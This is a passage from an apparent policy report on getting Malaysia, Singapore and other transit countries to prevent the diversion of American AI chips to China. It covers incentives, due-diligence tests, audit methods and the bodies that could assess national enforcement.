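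Repeated policy changes further weaken transit countries' reasons to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS dropped it. Governments that waited and complained did better than they would have by rushing to comply. The November rule is also open to comment until 19 January 2027, so the five countries have reason to argue before they legislate. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre projects contestable.

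### Whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips

Pressure might also lose its force if transit countries can buy chips elsewhere. If Chinese chips can replace American ones, Washington's refusal to sell hurts them less. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that selling to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the same argument could apply to Malaysia.

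The threat is credible mainly for the future. CNA reports that China's leading AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, especially for the early stages of training, despite years of official support for domestic chips. If these laboratories still need Nvidia, a Malaysian data centre that wants international customers probably does too. Chinese manufacturers also have to supply their home market first. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though its output has probably grown since.

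Malaysia has already come close to having to choose between American and Chinese chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew her remarks a day later. The government evidently valued American supply more at that time. Running a trained model requires less capable hardware than training one, so customers who only want to run published models could switch to Chinese chips sooner. A transit country with a working Chinese alternative would still want American chips, but it would ask for more in return for preventing their diversion.

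### Paid capacity-building and guaranteed supply

An exporting state can also pay for enforcement in transit countries. For more than two decades, the US State Department has run a programme that trains and equips foreign customs and licensing officials, and the EU has one too. For chips, such aid could fund inspectors, a registry and the landmark servers used to check chips' locations. China would have less to object to if the resulting system controlled shipments to every destination.

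Capacity-building mostly pays for E, the smallest term in the Malaysian example. The whole $50 million would lower the threshold for stopping smuggled servers from 12 points to about 10, and for stopping rentals from 55 to about 53. Such aid can therefore help a willing government that lacks staff, but it will not persuade one that prefers the income. Indonesia, which had no general permit system in 2025, may be willing but short of staff. If enforcement reduced Malaysia's chance of punishment by 30 points, it would take about $640 million a year in aid to make ending the rentals worthwhile, more than the budget requested for BIS.

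Guaranteeing supply to transit countries that enforce the rules is cheaper for the exporting state than paying them to do so. Suppose Malaysia thinks it has a 60% chance of being punished if it tolerates diversion and, because American policy is so unpredictable, a 30% chance even if it enforces. Enforcement then lowers its risk by only 30 points, which is too little to justify ending the rentals. If a credible guarantee cut the 30% risk to nearly zero, the reduction would be almost 60 points, and Malaysia would gain slightly by enforcing, without any payment or harsher threat.

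BIS has some of the tools to reward compliance. The November rule abolished a special authorisation for trusted data centres but left the general validated end-user programme in place, according to The National Law Review. Under that programme, BIS examines a foreign company once and then lets suppliers ship approved goods to it without separate licences. BIS could offer this status to Malaysian-owned data centres that accept inspections and report their large customers. This would also remove much of the advantage the rule gives their American competitors. BIS could extend the UAE's presumption of approval to any country that meets published conditions.

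The obstacle is that transit countries have reason to doubt American promises. Washington has reversed its policy on the H20 chip, the Diffusion Rule and two of Anthropic's models within about two years, so Malaysia would discount any promise that rests on an agency's discretion. A commitment in a binding bilateral agreement would be more credible, particularly if either side had to give notice before withdrawing. Even a year's notice would let a data centre finish installing the servers it had already financed.

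A guarantee also carries a risk for the United States, because a country that is sure of its chip supply may stop trying to prevent diversion. The United States could reduce that risk by making supply depend on periodic reviews, with a warning and time to correct faults before any cut. Malaysia would want some say in who conducts the reviews, since the only judge would otherwise be the government that supplies the chips and whose own companies compete for the same customers.

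## Judging whether a transit country has done enough

Before an exporting state can reward or punish a transit country for its enforcement, someone has to decide whether that enforcement is good enough. The answer depends on whether the country has a duty of result or a duty of conduct. The country breaches a duty of result whenever diversion occurs, but it breaches a duty of conduct only if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent diversion.

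### Reasonable steps and guaranteed results

If Malaysia had promised that no restricted chip would reach China through its territory, a single rack of restricted chips sent there from Port Klang under false papers would break that promise, even if customs had opened a thousand other crates that month. Under a duty of conduct, the shipment would only be a reason to ask questions, such as whether anyone had warned customs about the buyer and what customs did next.

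A duty of result is easier to judge, because the assessor only has to find a diverted rack and prove that it passed through the country. But it gives a government a reason not to look for diverted racks, since each one its inspectors trace becomes evidence against it. A duty of conduct removes that incentive, but it lets a government defend itself by citing procedures that nobody follows.

A treaty's wording does not always settle which kind of duty it creates. The unratified US–Malaysia agreement would require Malaysia to "ensure" that its companies do not undermine American controls, which sounds like a promise of a result. But in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a similar phrase, a state's "responsibility to ensure" that the mining companies it sponsors obey the rules, as a duty to use adequate means and make the best possible efforts. Malaysia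 would have a good argument for reading its own agreement the same way.

Drafters should list the measures a transit state must take, rather than simply require it to "prevent diversion". In the Bosnia case, the ICJ held that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. By the same logic, a careless transit state would not breach a duty to prevent diversion until diversion occurred. If the agreement lists specific measures, however, assessors could check every year whether the state has taken them.

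### A test with six elements

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river, the ICJ explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with a certain vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. Officials in Asia took a similar view of export controls at a forum in Manila in March 2026, saying that licensing procedures and control lists alone no longer show whether a system is effective, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

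Together with what the due diligence cases require on knowledge and capacity, this suggests six things to check:

1. A law in force covers the chips and the ways they move, including transit, and gives officials power over rented computing power.
2. A licensing office decides applications on their merits, refuses some, and can show how many.
3. Inspectors open cargo and visit data centres, choosing at least some of them at random.
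4. Prosecutors follow up credible evidence and bring charges serious enough to deter a profitable trade.
5. Officials answer other states' requests, act on their warnings, and report what they did.
6. Staff and money are in proportion to the traffic.

An assessor should not average a state's scores on the six elements, because a good statute cannot make up for a lack of inspections. A state that does nothing on one element should fail, however well it does on the rest. The assessor should also judge each decision by what officials knew at the time.

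The sixth element needs a benchmark, and the random-visit calculation can provide one. For 100 sites, five of them missing a rack, it gave 37 visits a year. For Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects, the figure would be 43. A team that made one visit a week could manage that, so a government with this many sites could hardly claim that it can't afford the visits.

Poorer countries might still ask for a lighter standard. The ICJ's climate opinion gives them some support, since it allows for differences in capability. The seabed chamber was stricter in 2011, largely because companies might otherwise register in whichever country demanded least of them. The same could happen with chips, because brokers can easily move. Scaling the duty to traffic seems fairer than scaling it to national wealth, since a poor country with three data centres would then need only a few inspectors.

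### The 1540 Committee's matrices

The committee that monitors Resolution 1540 keeps a matrix for each state. This table lists the resolution's requirements, with separate rows for transit, transshipment and re-export, and records the laws and enforcement measures that the committee's experts have found. *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), from the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank of academics, companies and officials, calls the matrices a useful reference for technical assistance and for identifying the main parts of a trade control system. The committee warns that the matrices do not measure compliance. An entry shows that a law exists, which is roughly the first element of the test.

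States have been fairly willing to report. About 185 of the UN's 193 members have sent the committee at least one report, and 157 have named an official as a point of contact. But a named contact may not reply. The Stimson Center's case study *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a survey that reached 105 of the 123 contacts that existed in 2020, and 34 answered.

The controls themselves also have large gaps. According to UNODA, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have enacted export control legislation. In the other five, an assessor would have to check whether any export law exists before looking for a transit rule in it.

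The committee can do little about such gaps. The Stimson Center explains that the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. The committee has also struggled to fill its posts. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025) records that it did not elect that year's chair until 2 June. In March 2026 the committee again had no chair, so the United States, as the Security Council's president that month, gave the annual briefing. Many Council members stressed at the meeting that vacancies among the experts needed to be filled.

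The committee has made some progress. In 2025 it adopted its first technical reference guide, on national export controls, 14 years after the Council first asked it to consider one. The guide is voluntary. The committee is now updating the matrices for a comprehensive review in 2027, but even a perfect matrix would cover only weapons of mass destruction, not ordinary sales of AI chips.

### The Financial Action Task Force's two sets of ratings

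The FATF rates a country's laws separately from how well they work in practice, so a country with good laws can still be rated poorly for how it applies them. Its assessors first rate how well the country's laws and institutions match each of 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. They then rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators pursue money laundering and courts punish it. To judge effectiveness, they visit the country, interview officials and banks, and ask for case files and statistics.

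Countries often adopt rules without applying them effectively. In a 2022 review of its own results, the FATF found that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act on them. The gap was especially wide for company ownership. About 52% of countries had the laws needed to find out who really controls a company, but only 9% met the effectiveness requirements. A regulator checking who rents chips through a Singapore subsidiary must also find out who controls the company. Given the FATF's results, a disclosure law alone would probably achieve little.

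The FATF's method of assessment suits chip diversion better than its subject matter does. Its standard on weapons proliferation covers finance, mainly the freezing of assets under UN sanctions. An assessor would learn whether a bank had blocked a payment for a North Korean company, but not whether customs officers had inspected a shipment.

### The Peddling Peril Index

The Institute for Science and International Security, a non-profit in Washington, publishes the only comprehensive public ranking of trade controls. In *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, partly because no international body has a mandate to evaluate how effective national controls are.

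The index gives up to 1,300 points: 400 each for enforcement and for preventing proliferation financing, 200 each for legislation and for monitoring trade, and 100 for international commitments. The average score was 579, up from 546 in 2021, and scores ranged from −188 to 1,083. Countries together earned 63% of the available points for legislation, but only 42% for enforcement and 30% for preventing proliferation financing. Only 76 countries had export control laws that counted as comprehensive under the index.

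This result, from a different field and method, agrees with the FATF's finding that laws are ahead of practice. But adding the scores together hides this gap in individual countries. Under this scoring, half of the points, 650, marks a relatively strong system in countries of transshipment concern. In principle, a country could reach 650 with full marks for commitments, legislation and monitoring, 150 points for financing, and none for enforcement.

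Rankings also depend heavily on what they measure. An older Economist Intelligence Unit index, which covered counterfeits, arms and wildlife, gave Singapore 69.8 points and Malaysia 71.8, according to KSL's *Singapore scores poorly in ability to prevent illicit trade*. Singapore had the strongest customs environment but lost points for failing to monitor its free trade zones.

The Peddling Peril Index also cannot settle whether a transit country has done enough to stop chip diversion. Its data are from 2022 and 2023, before Malaysia's chip directive and Singapore's server prosecutions, and its indicators mainly concern nuclear and other strategic goods.

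### Why seizures are ambiguous

Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers in June 2026 and 30 in October. Officers may have become good at finding smuggled servers, or a great many may be passing through. The customs department said the syndicate was using Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next leg of the journey, the Associated Press reports, so although the officers deserve credit for the find, the smugglers evidently thought Malaysia was a good place to try.

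The number of servers seized depends on both how many were smuggled and what share customs caught. The 102 servers seized could be half of 204 smuggled or a tenth of 1,020.

An audit of installed chips can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a country imports 10,000 AI servers a year for its own data centres, and smugglers try to send some of them abroad. Seizures rise from 50 in the first year to 100 in the second. Each year, an auditor picks 400 of that year's 10,000 servers at random and asks to see them. Servers held by customs count as present.

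| | Servers smugglers try to send out | Seized | Share caught | Lost abroad | Missing servers expected among the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 950 | 38 |
| Second year, if enforcement improved | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 | 36 |
| Second year, if smuggling doubled | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1,900 | 76 |

The seizure figures for the second year are identical in both cases, but the audit results differ widely. Chance would usually shift a count by no more than about 15, so the auditor could not tell 36 from 38 but would rarely confuse 36 with 76. The audit can also be used to estimate the share of attempts that customs stopped. If 36 of the 400 are missing, about 900 of the 10,000 are missing. Adding the 100 seized gives about 1,000 attempts, so customs stopped about a tenth.

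The audit works only for servers imported for installation. The October shipment was on its way from one Asian country to another, so no data centre would have reported it missing. For goods in transit, customs could open a random sample of crates, in addition to those it suspects, and count how many in the sample contain undeclared servers. The sample would probably need to be large. It would also have to include crates labelled as components, because smugglers used that label for both seized shipments.

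The US State Department already publishes the rate of problems it finds when it checks defence exports. Its Blue Lantern programme, which checks foreign end users, began 305 checks in more than 60 countries in fiscal year 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*. Officials use a watch list to help choose the cases, so the rate reflects suspicious exports more than exports in general. An audit meant to measure diversion also has to include buyers who are not under suspicion.

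### The test applied to Malaysia and Singapore

The marks below are based on public evidence up to the end of November 2026. "Unknown" means that this evidence does not settle the point, not that the country failed.

| Element | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force | Partly met: the chip directive covers export and transit but depends on a suspected weapons link; operators have only an instruction on rentals | Partly met: the law covers transit and transfers of technology, but its catch-all is limited to weapons of mass destruction and missiles |
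| Working licensing office | Partly met: the secretariat has a procedure for chips, but its record of approvals and refusals is unclear | Partly met: Singapore Customs can suspend or cancel permits, but its record on AI chips is unclear |
| Inspections | Partly met: customs found 102 servers in two shipments; routine checks on installed chips are not evident | Unknown: officers visited Megaspeed with BIS, but the extent of routine checks is unclear |
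| Prosecutions | Unknown: investigations are open, with no charges reported | Met: prosecutors have charged five people and six companies, and the authorities have frozen assets |
| Cooperation | Partly met: Malaysia says it is working with Singapore and the United States, but an official allegedly learned of a diversion in 2024 with no known result | Met: Singapore has made a joint visit with BIS and opened its export controls to a peer review |
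| Resources in proportion to traffic | Unknown | Unknown |

If both countries had a duty of conduct that covered commercial diversion, Malaysia would not yet have met it, because it had not listed the chips by October 2026. Lack of money does not explain the delay, since listing them takes only a ministerial order.

Singapore would come closer to having done enough, mainly because of its fraud prosecutions. They satisfy that part of the duty even though the reports mention no convictions, since a duty of conduct does not require the prosecutor to win. But fraud charges do not cover an honest resale to a commercial buyer, so Singapore's law has much the same gap as Malaysia's.

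Both governments could remove most of the "unknown" marks by publishing a page of figures each year on permits granted and refused, sites visited, cases opened, and staff assigned. If the figures showed that either government had, for example, three inspectors and had refused no permits, its mark would have to fall.

### Who could make the judgment

The exporting state has the best information about the first sale, through its licence files, suppliers and intelligence agencies, and it is entitled to decide where its own goods go. But refusing a licence is different from finding that another state has broken its obligations, and there are several reasons not to let the exporting state make that finding alone.

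The United States has an interest in how it judges a transit country, since its cloud companies compete with Malaysian ones and its officials use these judgments in tariff talks. Some of its evidence is secret, so the accused government cannot answer it. The United States may also be partly responsible when a transit country fails to stop diversion. Singapore says it received little information from the United States for its 2025 inquiry, and a fair assessor would have to ask what the exporting state knew and whether it shared that information.

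Exporting states can also reach different conclusions about the same country. In June 2026 Britain added Singapore to the destinations for an open licence covering certain dual-use goods, which spares exporters from applying for each shipment (Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*). An article in National Law Review describes Singapore's national controls as robust. Five months after Britain's decision, BIS judged that Singapore posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Both governments may have been right, since they were considering different goods, but Singapore could cite either assessment.

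In 2024, Singapore and the Philippines peer-reviewed each other's controls under Resolution 1540, and Japan funded and observed the exercise. Officials worked through case scenarios on catch-all controls and seizures and held a mock trial, according to UNODA's *The Governments of the Philippines and Singapore held a peer review* (2024). Such exercises can show whether officials know how to use their powers, which a matrix cannot. However, the two governments chose the topics themselves, and their outcome document, *UNSCR 1540 (2004) Peer Review Exercise on Export Controls* (2024), lists effective practices and joint recommendations without rating either country.

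A more credible assessment would combine the peer review with the FATF's method. A team from several countries, including at least one exporter and one other transit state, would apply published criteria and rate the country's law and practice separately. Accredited auditors would count chips and give the team the totals without customers' names. The assessed government could reply before publication, and BIS could take the ratings into account when it reviews licences. ASEAN could be a starting point, since its members are preparing a leaders' declaration on strategic trade.

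Neighbours assessing one another may be lenient in the hope of the same treatment later, or harsh on a rival for data-centre investment. Including an exporting country from outside the region on the team would help with leniency, and random audits would help with both problems, because it is hard to dispute that a server is missing. China would be harder to include. It takes part in FATF assessments because it accepts the standard, but it would be very unlikely to help rate other countries on how well they keep chips from Chinese companies. It might join if the criteria covered only weapons and terrorist uses, but the ratings would then be of little use for judging how well countries prevent most diversion.
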